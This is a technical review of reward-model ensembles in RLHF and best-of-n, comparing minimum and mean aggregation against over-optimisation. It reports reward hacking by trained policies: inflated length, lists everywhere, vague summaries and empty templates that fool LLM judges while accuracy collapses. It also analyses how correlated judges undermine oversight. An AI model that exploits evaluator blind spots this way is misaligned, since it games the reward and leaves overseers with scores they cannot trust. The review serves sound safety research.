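Razin and colleagues suggest that using several reward models could reduce the risk of low variance, but they don't test the minimum, so the following example is an inference from their theorem. Suppose each of five members scores a response as quality plus independent noise, both Gaussian with variance 1. The scores have variance 2 for a single member, 1.45 for the minimum and 1.2 for the mean, so in this example taking the minimum reduces variance less than averaging does. The bound on training time is 11% higher for the minimum and 19% higher for the mean than for a single member.

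Pass-or-fail judges are a harder case. If each of five independent judges passes half the responses, all five pass only one in 32. The reward variance falls from 0.25 to 0.03, which doubles the bound. In about 60% of groups of 16 responses, none would pass, so methods that compare responses within a group would get no training signal from them. But if each judge passes 90%, all five pass 59%, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.24. The greatest danger is a member that gives nearly every response the same very low score. The minimum then equals that member's score and is almost flat, while the mean still varies with the other members' scores.

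Rescaling the scores can undo a uniform loss of spread, but it can't separate responses with identical scores. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards to increase their variance under the initial policy, and argues from the theorem that this makes training faster. But the theorem only gives a lower bound on training time, and reducing that bound doesn't guarantee faster training.

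As noted earlier, a weaker reward signal can make the minimum look safer than it is, and slower learning adds to this problem. Researchers can check for it by comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model as well as at equal training time.

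## Shared errors and what the minimum cannot remove

As before, let $q(y)$ be the true quality of response $y$ and $\varepsilon_i(y) = r_i(y) - q(y)$ the error of member $i$. Then

$$\min_i r_i(y) = q(y) + \min_i \varepsilon_i(y),$$

so the minimum never overestimates quality if, for every response, at least one member doesn't.

### The guarantee and its price

Suppose this condition holds for all $n$ candidates in best-of-n. Let $\hat y$ be the candidate with the highest minimum and $y^*$ the candidate with the highest true quality. Then

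$$q(\hat y) \;\ge\; \min_i r_i(\hat y) \;\ge\; \min_i r_i(y^*) \;=\; q(y^*) + \min_i \varepsilon_i(y^*).$$

The selected response is therefore worse than the best one by at most the largest underestimate that any member makes about $y^*$. An underestimate that is equal for all responses does no harm, because it leaves their order unchanged. With five independent standard normal errors, for example, the minimum is 1.16 too low on average, but the harm comes from variation around that average. The standard deviation is 0.67 for the minimum, compared with 0.45 for the mean of the five scores.

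The condition must hold for every response, and optimisation favours the exceptions. If all members overrate the same 1% of responses, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. The nearest large-scale evidence on how often all models are wrong together comes from question answering. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a bad solution, so these figures are only a rough guide to reward models, but they make it implausible that, for every response, at least one member is right.

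### Normal errors

The frequency of joint overestimates depends on how the errors are distributed. The tail calculations below are illustrations that use simple assumptions, not published findings about reward models.

A standard normal error exceeds 1 with probability 0.159. For five independent errors, the chance that all exceed 1 is $0.159^5$, about 1 in 10,000. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 67.

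For the general case, let the errors be jointly normal with mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair. Their average has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\varepsilon) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number of members, $k_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent members whose average would be equally accurate. At $\rho = 0.5$, five members count as 1.67 independent members, and even an unlimited number would count as only 2.

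If every error exceeds $t$, so does their average, and a normal variable with variance $\sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds $t$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2 k_{\text{eff}}/2\sigma^2}$. The chance of a joint overestimate can't be larger than that. Nor is it much smaller. At the point where all errors equal $t$, their joint density is a constant times the same exponential, and it stays within a constant factor of that value across a cube with sides proportional to $1/t$. The volume of the cube shrinks only as $t^{-k}$, far more slowly than the exponential. Hence, for large $t$ and $\rho<1$,

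$$\log P(\text{all errors exceed } t) \;\approx\; -\frac{t^2\,k_{\text{eff}}}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The formula gives the rate at which the probability declines, not its size. At $t = \sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the exponential is 0.43, but the true probability is 0.015.

The error of the mean has the same exponent. It exceeds 1 more often than the error of the minimum, with probability 0.098 in the correlated example, but much of that difference arises because the minimum is lower for all responses alike. For selection, a better comparison is how closely each score tracks quality. If quality is normal with variance 1 and independent of the errors, the correlations between score and quality are as follows.

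| Correlation with true quality | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Minimum of five | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Mean of five | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Under these assumptions no rule can beat the mean, because the scores of equally good members contain no information about quality beyond their average. The minimum adds noise, but the gap between the two rules narrows as the errors become more correlated. With normal errors and a strong shared component, the two rules should therefore select similar responses.

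### Heavy tails

The minimum does much better than the mean if a single member occasionally makes an enormous mistake. Suppose each member's error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-\alpha}$ for $t \ge 1$, independently of the others. The minimum exceeds $t$ only if all $k$ errors do, which has probability $t^{-k\alpha}$. When the mean exceeds a large $t$, it is usually because one error exceeds $kt$. This has probability about $k(kt)^{-\alpha}$, so the exponent stays at $\alpha$. With five members, $\alpha = 3$ and $t = 10$, the chance of exceeding $t$ is 1 in 1,000 for one member, 1 in 25,000 for the mean and 1 in $10^{15}$ for the minimum.

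Even a few shared errors remove most of this advantage. If a tenth of each member's extreme errors come from patterns that all five overrate equally, the chance at $t=10$ is about 1 in 10,000 for the minimum and 1 in 7,400 for the mean. Heavy tails can also produce large underestimates. If these are as common as large overestimates, the minimum is at least 10 points too low for about one response in 200. Best-of-n can usually find another good candidate, but a policy in training may learn to avoid a good kind of answer altogether.

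Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse best-of-$n$ as $n$ grows, when quality is bounded and the error is independent of it. With normal errors, the quality of the selected response rises towards the best attainable. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall as $e^{-t/b}$, it levels off. With power-law tails, it eventually returns to the average quality of a random response, because the highest scores then come from extreme errors, regardless of quality.

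Taking the minimum of several independent members does not change whether quality levels off or eventually returns to average as candidates are added. With Laplace errors, quality levels off at a higher value. If half of all responses are correct, a correct response is worth one extra point and $b=1$, the share of correct selections levels off at 73% with one member and 99.3% with five. With power-law errors, quality still returns to average, but only after many more candidates. Gui and colleagues simulated selection from up to 512 candidates with errors drawn from Student's $t$ distribution. Quality declined in every setting with a tail exponent between 2.5 and 6, but was still rising at 512 candidates when the exponent was 30. The minimum of five independent members with exponent 6 has exponent 30, so its decline would probably begin beyond 512 candidates.

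Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential. They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It gives responses that score above $t$ a total probability of $1/t$, which raises the average by at least about one point. The divergence is roughly

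$$\frac1t \log\frac{1}{t\,P(\text{score}>t)},$$

and it vanishes as $t$ grows. For a tail of $t^{-3}$ and $t = 100$, the cost is about 0.08 nats. The minimum of five independent scores with that tail still counts as heavy-tailed, and the same manoeuvre costs 0.64 nats, or only 0.013 at $t = 10{,}000$. So the minimum doesn't exclude such a policy. But at $t=100$ the policy has to find responses that together have a probability of $10^{-30}$ under the reference policy, which no training run would come across by sampling.

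Best-of-n can't exploit heavy tails so easily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that its average score is at most a constant multiple of $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$ when tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$. Some heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition.

### Which tail is realistic?

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but its result on random token sequences was ambiguous. The smaller model's scores on random token sequences were approximately normal. An adversarial search for high-scoring token sequences also found little to exploit. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results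 are decent evidence against very heavy tails in the two models' scores, but they don't measure the models' errors, and a better search might find more to exploit.

Gui and colleagues had four reward models score 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions, and compared the scores directly with correctness. None showed a clear decline in accuracy as $n$ grew when given both question and answer, but accuracy with one model fell by 6 percentage points between $n=4$ and $n=256$ when it was given only the answers. In a larger public collection, with 32 responses per prompt and 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and confined to code generation. These sample sizes are too small to rule out failures at larger $n$, because a defect in the top 0.01% of responses hardly shows until $n$ approaches 10,000.

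If the errors in the experiments by Gao and colleagues had light tails, the fall in the gold score needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, in which case even normally distributed errors can cause a decline. Gui and colleagues prove that if the standard deviation of the error varies with quality, then as n goes to infinity, best-of-n selects responses from the quality level with the most variable errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* relies on the same effect when incorrect answers win because their scores are more spread out. In one simulation in which bad responses had the noisiest scores, best-of-n ended up worse than random selection.

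The minimum doesn't change this limit when the members' errors are independent given quality. At score $s$, taking the minimum multiplies the exponent $(s-q)^2/2\sigma(q)^2$ by $k$ at every quality level, so the level with the largest $\sigma$ still dominates, but at a larger $n$. The case for the minimum over the mean is therefore strongest if extreme errors are heavy-tailed and not shared between members, and the evidence for heavy tails in reward models is weak so far.

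### What scores alone cannot reveal

The effective number of members depends on their errors, which nobody can observe without knowing true quality. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that developers can't estimate shared error from how much the members disagree either.

Split each error into $\varepsilon_i = c + u_i$, where $c$ is the shared error and $u_i$ the individual error, all independent with mean zero. With $s^2$ for the variance of the scores across members, as before,

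$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\varepsilon) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Averaging reduces only the individual errors $u_i$, and disagreement measures only those errors. Five members with $\mathrm{Var}(c)=1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u)=0.1$ hardly disagree ($\mathbb{E}[s^2] = 0.08$), yet the error of their mean has a variance of 1.02. With $\mathrm{Var}(c)=0$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u)=2$, $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ is twenty times as large, but the variance of the mean's error is only 0.4. Taking the minimum does not remove the shared error $c$ either, since $\min_i(c+u_i) = c + \min_i u_i$.

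The proof that scores can't identify shared error takes two lines. For any function $h$ of the response that averages zero for the prompt,

$$r_i = q + \varepsilon_i = (q+h) + (\varepsilon_i - h).$$

No statistic computed from the scores can show whether the reward models share an error, because true quality $q$ with errors $\varepsilon_i$ gives the same scores as true quality $q+h$ with errors $\varepsilon_i-h$. For example, if every model gives long answers an extra half point, either the models share a bias towards length or long answers really are that much better.

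Extra assumptions or outside information can make it possible to estimate shared error. *CARE* (2026) assumes that hidden factors such as length or style influence several judges at once, and estimates those factors from the scores. The alternative is an anchor, an external measurement of quality such as a unit test or a held-out judge. If the anchor is noisy, subtracting it from every score adds the variance of its noise, $\tau^2$, to the variance of each estimated error and to every covariance, which looks exactly like shared error. Afrin and Shihab remove this bias with two anchors whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble members' errors. They compute the members' errors once against each anchor and take the covariance between the two versions, so that the anchors' noise cancels on average. Suitable pairs of anchors may be hard to find. Two held-out reward models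 from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

They also bound how far selection can exploit the error that remains. Assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and let $v$ be the corresponding variance for the mean's error. For $n$ candidates and any $\lambda>0$,

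$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \bar\varepsilon(y_j)\big] \;\le\; \frac{\log n}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2},$$

and the best choice of $\lambda$ gives $\sqrt{2v\log n}$. Apart from any constant offset, the mean score of the selected response overstates its quality by no more than this on average. The expected loss in quality relative to the best candidate is at most twice as large. For normal errors with $\sigma=1$ and $n=32$, the bound on overstatement is 2.63 for one member, 1.18 for five independent members and 2.04 for five correlated at 0.5.

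Afrin and Shihab prove these bounds for the mean and other fixed weights, not for the minimum, whose weight moves to a different member from response to response. The first bound extends easily, because the minimum never exceeds the mean and so can't overstate quality by more. The second doesn't, because the minimum may badly underrate the best candidate. A similar argument gives a bound on the minimum's expected loss of

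$$\sqrt{2v\log n} + \sigma\sqrt{2\log(kn)},$$

if the members have no offsets. The second term contains the full $\sigma$ of a single member, which averaging would have reduced. At $n=100$ with five members correlated at 0.5, this comes to 5.9, against 4.7 for the mean. Both are upper limits, so they don't prove that the minimum actually loses more.

A further theorem covers any fixed rule, including the minimum, when scores are bounded and two suitable anchors exist. The theorem gave no useful limit on the real task where Afrin and Shihab tried it. They had 80 pairs of responses for estimating the error variance but would have needed about 100,000. All the bounds assume a known distribution of candidates. If the optimiser adapts to earlier scores, the assumption about the errors has to hold again at every step, and Afrin and Shihab warn that this assumption can fail when a policy trains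 against the ensemble.

### Measured correlations between models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for those factors. In the regression for the first leaderboard, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong.

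Twenty models also rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to what reward models do. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Five ensemble members with that correlation would be equivalent to 1.4 independent members. But every model's rating was compared with the same human label, so errors in the labels inflate this correlation, just as a noisy anchor does.

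Shared mistakes also affect how models judge each other. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity as the agreement between two models' answers beyond what their accuracies alone would produce, counting two different wrong answers as disagreement. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without reference answers. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.84 with the similarity between judge and model. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Among 130 models, similarity also rose with accuracy, even between different developers. More accurate ensemble members may therefore be less independent,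 and if they all resemble the policy, they are likely to overlook the same mistakes in its responses.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of a panel. Nine judges from seven model families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Randomly shuffling errors among items of similar difficulty left a correlation of only 0.06, so hard items explain little of the 0.39. On 1,000 items from RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

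Using judges from different developers helped surprisingly little. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Kohli studied majority votes, but the results are also relevant to the minimum, which for pass-or-fail judgements amounts to requiring unanimity. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with an expected 0.02% or so for independent errors. The evidence for trained reward models is thinner. Afrin and Shihab found that four of them, from three model families, were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, though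 they measured errors against a single held-out reward model, so the true figure may be higher.

Even accurate pairwise correlations don't determine how often the minimum fails. Suppose three judges each wrongly pass half of all bad responses, and any two of them are independent. If the number of judges fooled is always one or three, with each of the four possible patterns equally likely, all three are fooled a quarter of the time. If it is always zero or two, all three are never fooled. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. Chen proves this in general. Chen also finds that a normal model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of the 67 models predicted that all would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, when in fact all failed on 5.2%. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but the calculations above, which assume normal errors,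 may also underestimate joint failures. A developer who wants to know how often the minimum fails has to count joint failures on responses of known quality, preferably ones that an optimiser has already selected.

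## Experiments on language models and judges

Researchers test how often joint failures matter in practice by optimising against a whole ensemble and measuring quality by other means. Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind on language models in 2023, using the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues.

### Synthetic labels and a gold model

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences stood in for true quality and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on those labels, each with 44 million parameters in most runs. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. To imitate disagreement among annotators, the researchers also made a version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped,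 using the same flipped labels for all five models.

Best-of-n used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or 8.4 nats by the usual formula. Without label noise, the mean, the minimum and the variance rule all avoided over-optimisation and raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With noise, the gain was up to about 75% according to the body of the paper and up to 70% according to its abstract. Of the three rules, only the mean over-optimised with noise.

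A percentage gain in a reward model's score depends on where its zero is set, so win rates are easier to interpret. In the noisy runs at $n = 12{,}500$, the response chosen by the minimum had a higher gold score than a single model's choice in 58.3% of comparisons, compared with 58.2% for the variance rule and 57.8% for the mean. By this measure, over-optimisation of the mean had done little damage, though a win rate can miss large losses on a few prompts.

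The rules differed more under PPO, which ran for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent it under both rules, with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2. With noisy labels, the mean got its best final score at a weight of 0.1. With the smallest reward models (7 million parameters) and noisy labels, the policy trained on the minimum beat the single-model policies in 57.9% of comparisons, and the policy trained on the mean beat them in 50.8%.

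These results held when Coste and colleagues raised the label noise to 35% or extended training to 10,000 steps. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three. However, most of the PPO comparisons used one training run per setting.

When a policy trained on the mean of the noisy members, the variance among their scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial level, compared with an increase of only about 20% under the variance rule. The first policy was evidently exploiting responses that some members overrated and others didn't, and a minimum can remove those errors. When the researchers ran best-of-n against each member alone, the one with the highest validation loss didn't over-optimise, while others with lower losses did, so a developer could not have used validation loss to identify the safe member.

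The gold score is a reward model's rating of an answer, not a measure of whether the answer is correct. Coste and colleagues print several policies' answers to a request for the airport nearest to Seattle. The policy trained on one reward model repeated over and over that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained on the minimum was more readable but put the airport 43 miles away, and the one trained on the variance rule put it 70 miles east of the city. Seattle–Tacoma airport is about 14 miles south of the centre.

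### Human labels and larger evaluators

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks: predicting human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, predicting human preferences between replies in a dialogue, and judging whether news summaries were factual. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretraining ensemble" contains one model from each of the five pretrainings, while a "fine-tuning ensemble" contains five models that share a pretraining, much like the ensembles of Coste and colleagues.

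The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88, while models from the same pretraining gave that summary 2.63 and models from other pretrainings gave it 2.35. Models from the same pretraining therefore reveal less than half as much overestimation as models from other pretrainings.

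The next table gives the share of prompts on which a larger T5 evaluator scored the selected response above one from the starting policy. Selection is best-of-64 for summaries and best-of-32 for dialogue. All ensembles are pretraining ensembles.

| | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 770M | Summaries, 3B | Dialogue, 220M | Dialogue, 770M | Dialogue, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 | 77.9 |
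| Mean | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 79.7 |
| Median | 71.5 | 84.6 | 88.9 | 74.9 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 72.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 79.2 |

The minimum beat a single model in every column but lost to the mean in five of the six, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. The exception was the column for the smallest summary models, where the two cautious rules came first. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance among the members matters more there, but they judge the minimum inferior to the alternatives overall. The overall ranking agrees with the earlier calculations for normal errors, in which the mean of equally good members tracks quality best. Best-of-64 amounts to only 3.2 nats, so it rarely reaches the extreme individual errors on which the minimum would do better.

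Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further, and there over-optimisation survived in some of the ensembles. In dialogue with the smallest reward models, halving the KL penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.025 had these effects on the evaluator's average score:

| | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
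| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

The published training results don't include the minimum. The nearest substitute, the mean minus the standard deviation, did not reliably beat the mean. At the weaker penalty it did better than the mean for the fine-tuning ensemble and worse for the pretraining ensemble, and the same happened with the smallest models for Reddit summaries. Using larger ensemble members from different pretraining runs helped more. With the 3-billion-parameter pretraining ensembles, the evaluator's score was still rising at the weakest penalty tried.

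### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the outputs of policies trained on the mean of a pretraining ensemble with those of policies trained on each of its members, all with 770 million parameters, and found five writing patterns that the ensemble did not prevent.

In dialogue, about 8% of the replies in the preference data contain a list, whether annotators preferred or rejected them, but roughly 50% of the policy's replies did after training. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the post. Annotators had only slightly favoured summaries that were longer or copied more, but optimisation amplified that preference far beyond anything in the data. When trained to summarise news articles factually, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors.

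Taking the minimum does not protect against a habit that raises every member's score. This seems to apply to the longer Reddit summaries and the vaguer news summaries, because the policies trained on individual members changed in the same way. The case of lists is less clear, because only three of the five members raised the share of lists to about half when used alone. The other two may have rewarded lists less, in which case the minimum might have limited them even though the mean did not.

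Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to distance from the training data. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training examples, but far from those examples they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which makes their agreement look like confidence.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that ensembles usually beat single reward models, and that reinforcement learning can still over-optimise against an ensemble if the KL penalty is weak enough. They differ on whether the minimum is better than the mean, and whether an ensemble with a small KL penalty prevents over-optimisation.

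Label noise probably explains part of the first disagreement, and Coste and colleagues tested its effect. In their best-of-n runs, the minimum prevented over-optimisation that the mean allowed, but only when they flipped labels. Without flipped labels they had trouble producing over-optimisation, even with 12,500 responses, so there was little for the minimum to prevent. Randomly flipped labels have no pattern to learn, and networks with different seeds may fit them in different ways, which would produce errors that differ between members. A consistent bias among human annotators does have a pattern, which every member can learn.

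The strength of selection probably explains more of the difference. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the minimum with the mean at 2.5 and 3.2 nats, while Coste and colleagues found that the mean over-optimised in runs of up to 8.4 nats. The findings are compatible, because the minimum can be slightly worse than the mean under mild selection and safer under strong selection. Neither study varied the strength of selection using the other's reward models, so this explanation remains untested.

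For reinforcement learning the distances are hard to compare. Coste and colleagues report KL divergences of up to 150, but they estimate them as half the average squared log-ratio, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]$, where $\ell$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become. The true divergence is $\mathbb{E}[\ell]$, which is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]}$. If $\ell$ refers to whole responses, as their formula implies, a reported value of 150 means a true divergence of at most $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17 nats.

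The two studies also reached those distances differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each penalty weight, for 20,000 steps in the two preference tasks, while Coste and colleagues tracked the scores during a single run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its distance, and so may not have fully exploited the ensemble. The 10,000-step runs partly address this objection, since performance stayed close to its best.

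The amount of over-optimisation measured also depends on the evaluator. Because their larger T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data, as a judge. The same policies showed more over-optimisation when PaLM 2 judged them. An evaluator that shares its training data with the ensemble apparently shares some of its mistakes and so fails to detect them. Coste and colleagues used one gold model both to label the data and to grade the results, and had no outside evaluator.

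A related explanation is the source of the labels. In a gold-model experiment, the gold model's scores define quality. If it learned from human annotators to score lists highly, a policy that writes lists everywhere counts as a success. Shared errors can still arise when all the small models mispredict the gold model's scores in the same way, but the experiment cannot detect errors that the gold model inherited from people. This seems the best explanation for why Coste and colleagues are more optimistic about eliminating over-optimisation. Testing it would require training the same ensembles on both gold-model and human labels, which neither study did.

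Two other differences between the studies should have had the opposite effect. Eisenstein and colleagues added a centring penalty that gives members a common zero, while Coste and colleagues describe no such step. Inconsistent zero points should harm the minimum without changing the mean's ranking, yet the minimum did better in the study without centring. The members in Coste and colleagues' study also all shared a pretrained model, which should have made them less useful as an ensemble. Neither difference is needed to explain the results, but without a direct test the size of their effects is unclear.

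### Six rules on school mathematics

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab compared aggregation rules on a task with checkable answers. Their five "judges" are trained reward models from three model families. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 school mathematics problems. The researchers used 200 problems to tune the rules and do other calibration, and the remaining 120 to test which rule selected a correct solution most often.

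No rule differed reliably from the mean. The published rates correspond to the following numbers of correct selections:

| Rule | Correct selections out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, which estimates hidden shared factors | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 13 |
| Weights chosen from the members' error covariances | 13 |

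The minimum selected a correct solution on one more problem than the mean did, with a 95% interval from about two fewer to five more. The test was also very hard for every rule, because the model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right. Across the 120 problems, random selection would have found about 4 correct solutions, and perfect selection would have found 44. With so few correct solutions, even a substantial difference between the rules could go undetected, so the result is weak evidence that they are equally good.

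The comparison is more informative about inflated scores. Afrin and Shihab measured how far the combined score of the selected solution overstated its quality, after removing constant offsets. Using all five members instead of one reduced this overstatement by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139) and raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (0.3 to 5.8). Only the covariance weights did as well as the mean at limiting the overstatement, so the minimum inflated the selected scores more than the mean did.

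The minimum never exceeds the mean, but once constant offsets are removed, the comparison depends on how much the error varies between responses. The error seems to vary more for the minimum than for the mean, as in the earlier example with normal errors.

### Training against four judges

Selecting from 32 solutions applies mild optimisation pressure, and training a policy can apply far more. The training runs by Yan and colleagues, described earlier, appear to have used the lowest of five scores, but the scores came from heads on one shared network, so they probably share errors.

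Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used separate language models as judges but took the average rather than the minimum. Each judge receives a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct?". The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to "Yes". When a 4-billion-parameter policy served as its own judge, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the reward came from the true answers.

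When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or declaring it the only logical conclusion, and the judge tended to accept them.

The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four judges: the policy itself and frozen copies of three models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but the late collapse returned. The policy had again found empty templates, which most of the judges accepted.

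This average is stricter than it sounds. Suppose three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The ordinary average of the probabilities is 0.68, while averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.29. And since no log-probability can exceed zero, the lowest of four is never below four times their average:

$$\min_j \log p_j \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{4}\log p_j \;=\; 4\cdot\frac14\sum_{j=1}^{4}\log p_j.$$

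If training pushes the average up to −0.05, for example, every judge must be giving "Yes" a probability of at least $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%. A policy that brings this average close to its ceiling has exploited errors in all four judges, and it would score well on their minimum too. At lower averages, one judge could still be giving "Yes" a low probability, and the minimum would give that judge's score more weight than the average does. Rentschler and Roberts didn't train on the minimum, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would have delayed the collapse.

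One member of the panel was the policy being trained, and another, SmolLM3, had already led to falling accuracy when it was the only judge. A panel of stronger and fully independent judges might last longer.

Giving the judge a small amount of outside information worked better than adding three extra judges. For a fraction of the training problems, Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer before asking the question. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training when they did this for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. An empty template that persuades a judge on most problems fails whenever the judge can compare the response with the correct answer. Those failures can bring large penalties for the policy, because a log-probability has no lower limit.

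## Building ensembles whose members err differently

An exploit gets a high minimum score only if every member scores it highly, so the value of an ensemble depends on how its members differ. Reward models can differ in their random seed, their share of the data or the pretrained network they start from, and judges can also differ in their prompt. Members that have more in common take less compute and memory to add, but they usually share more mistakes. The figures below are rough compute and memory requirements for a network of 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, where a full pass means running the whole network on the response.

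| Members differ in | Training one more member | Scoring with one more member |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (judges only) | nothing | a full pass |
| Output head on a shared encoder | a few thousand weights | almost nothing |
| Low-rank adapter on a shared network | under 1% of the weights | a full pass, but little extra memory |
| Seed or order of the data | a full fine-tuning | a full pass and 14 GB of memory |
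| Share of the data | a full fine-tuning on fewer comparisons | a full pass and 14 GB |
| Pretraining run | a pretraining and a fine-tuning | a full pass and 14 GB |
| Architecture or model family | a fine-tuning, if someone has released the pretrained weights | a full pass and 14 GB or so |

Splitting the data among members makes sense only when there are many comparisons. If five members split 10,000 comparisons, each gets 2,000, and Gao and colleagues found that their reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about that many. Sampling with replacement lets each member see more of the data, about 63% of the distinct comparisons, but any two members share many of them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles expose more errors when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they differ only in fine-tuning seed, but few developers can afford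 five pretraining runs.

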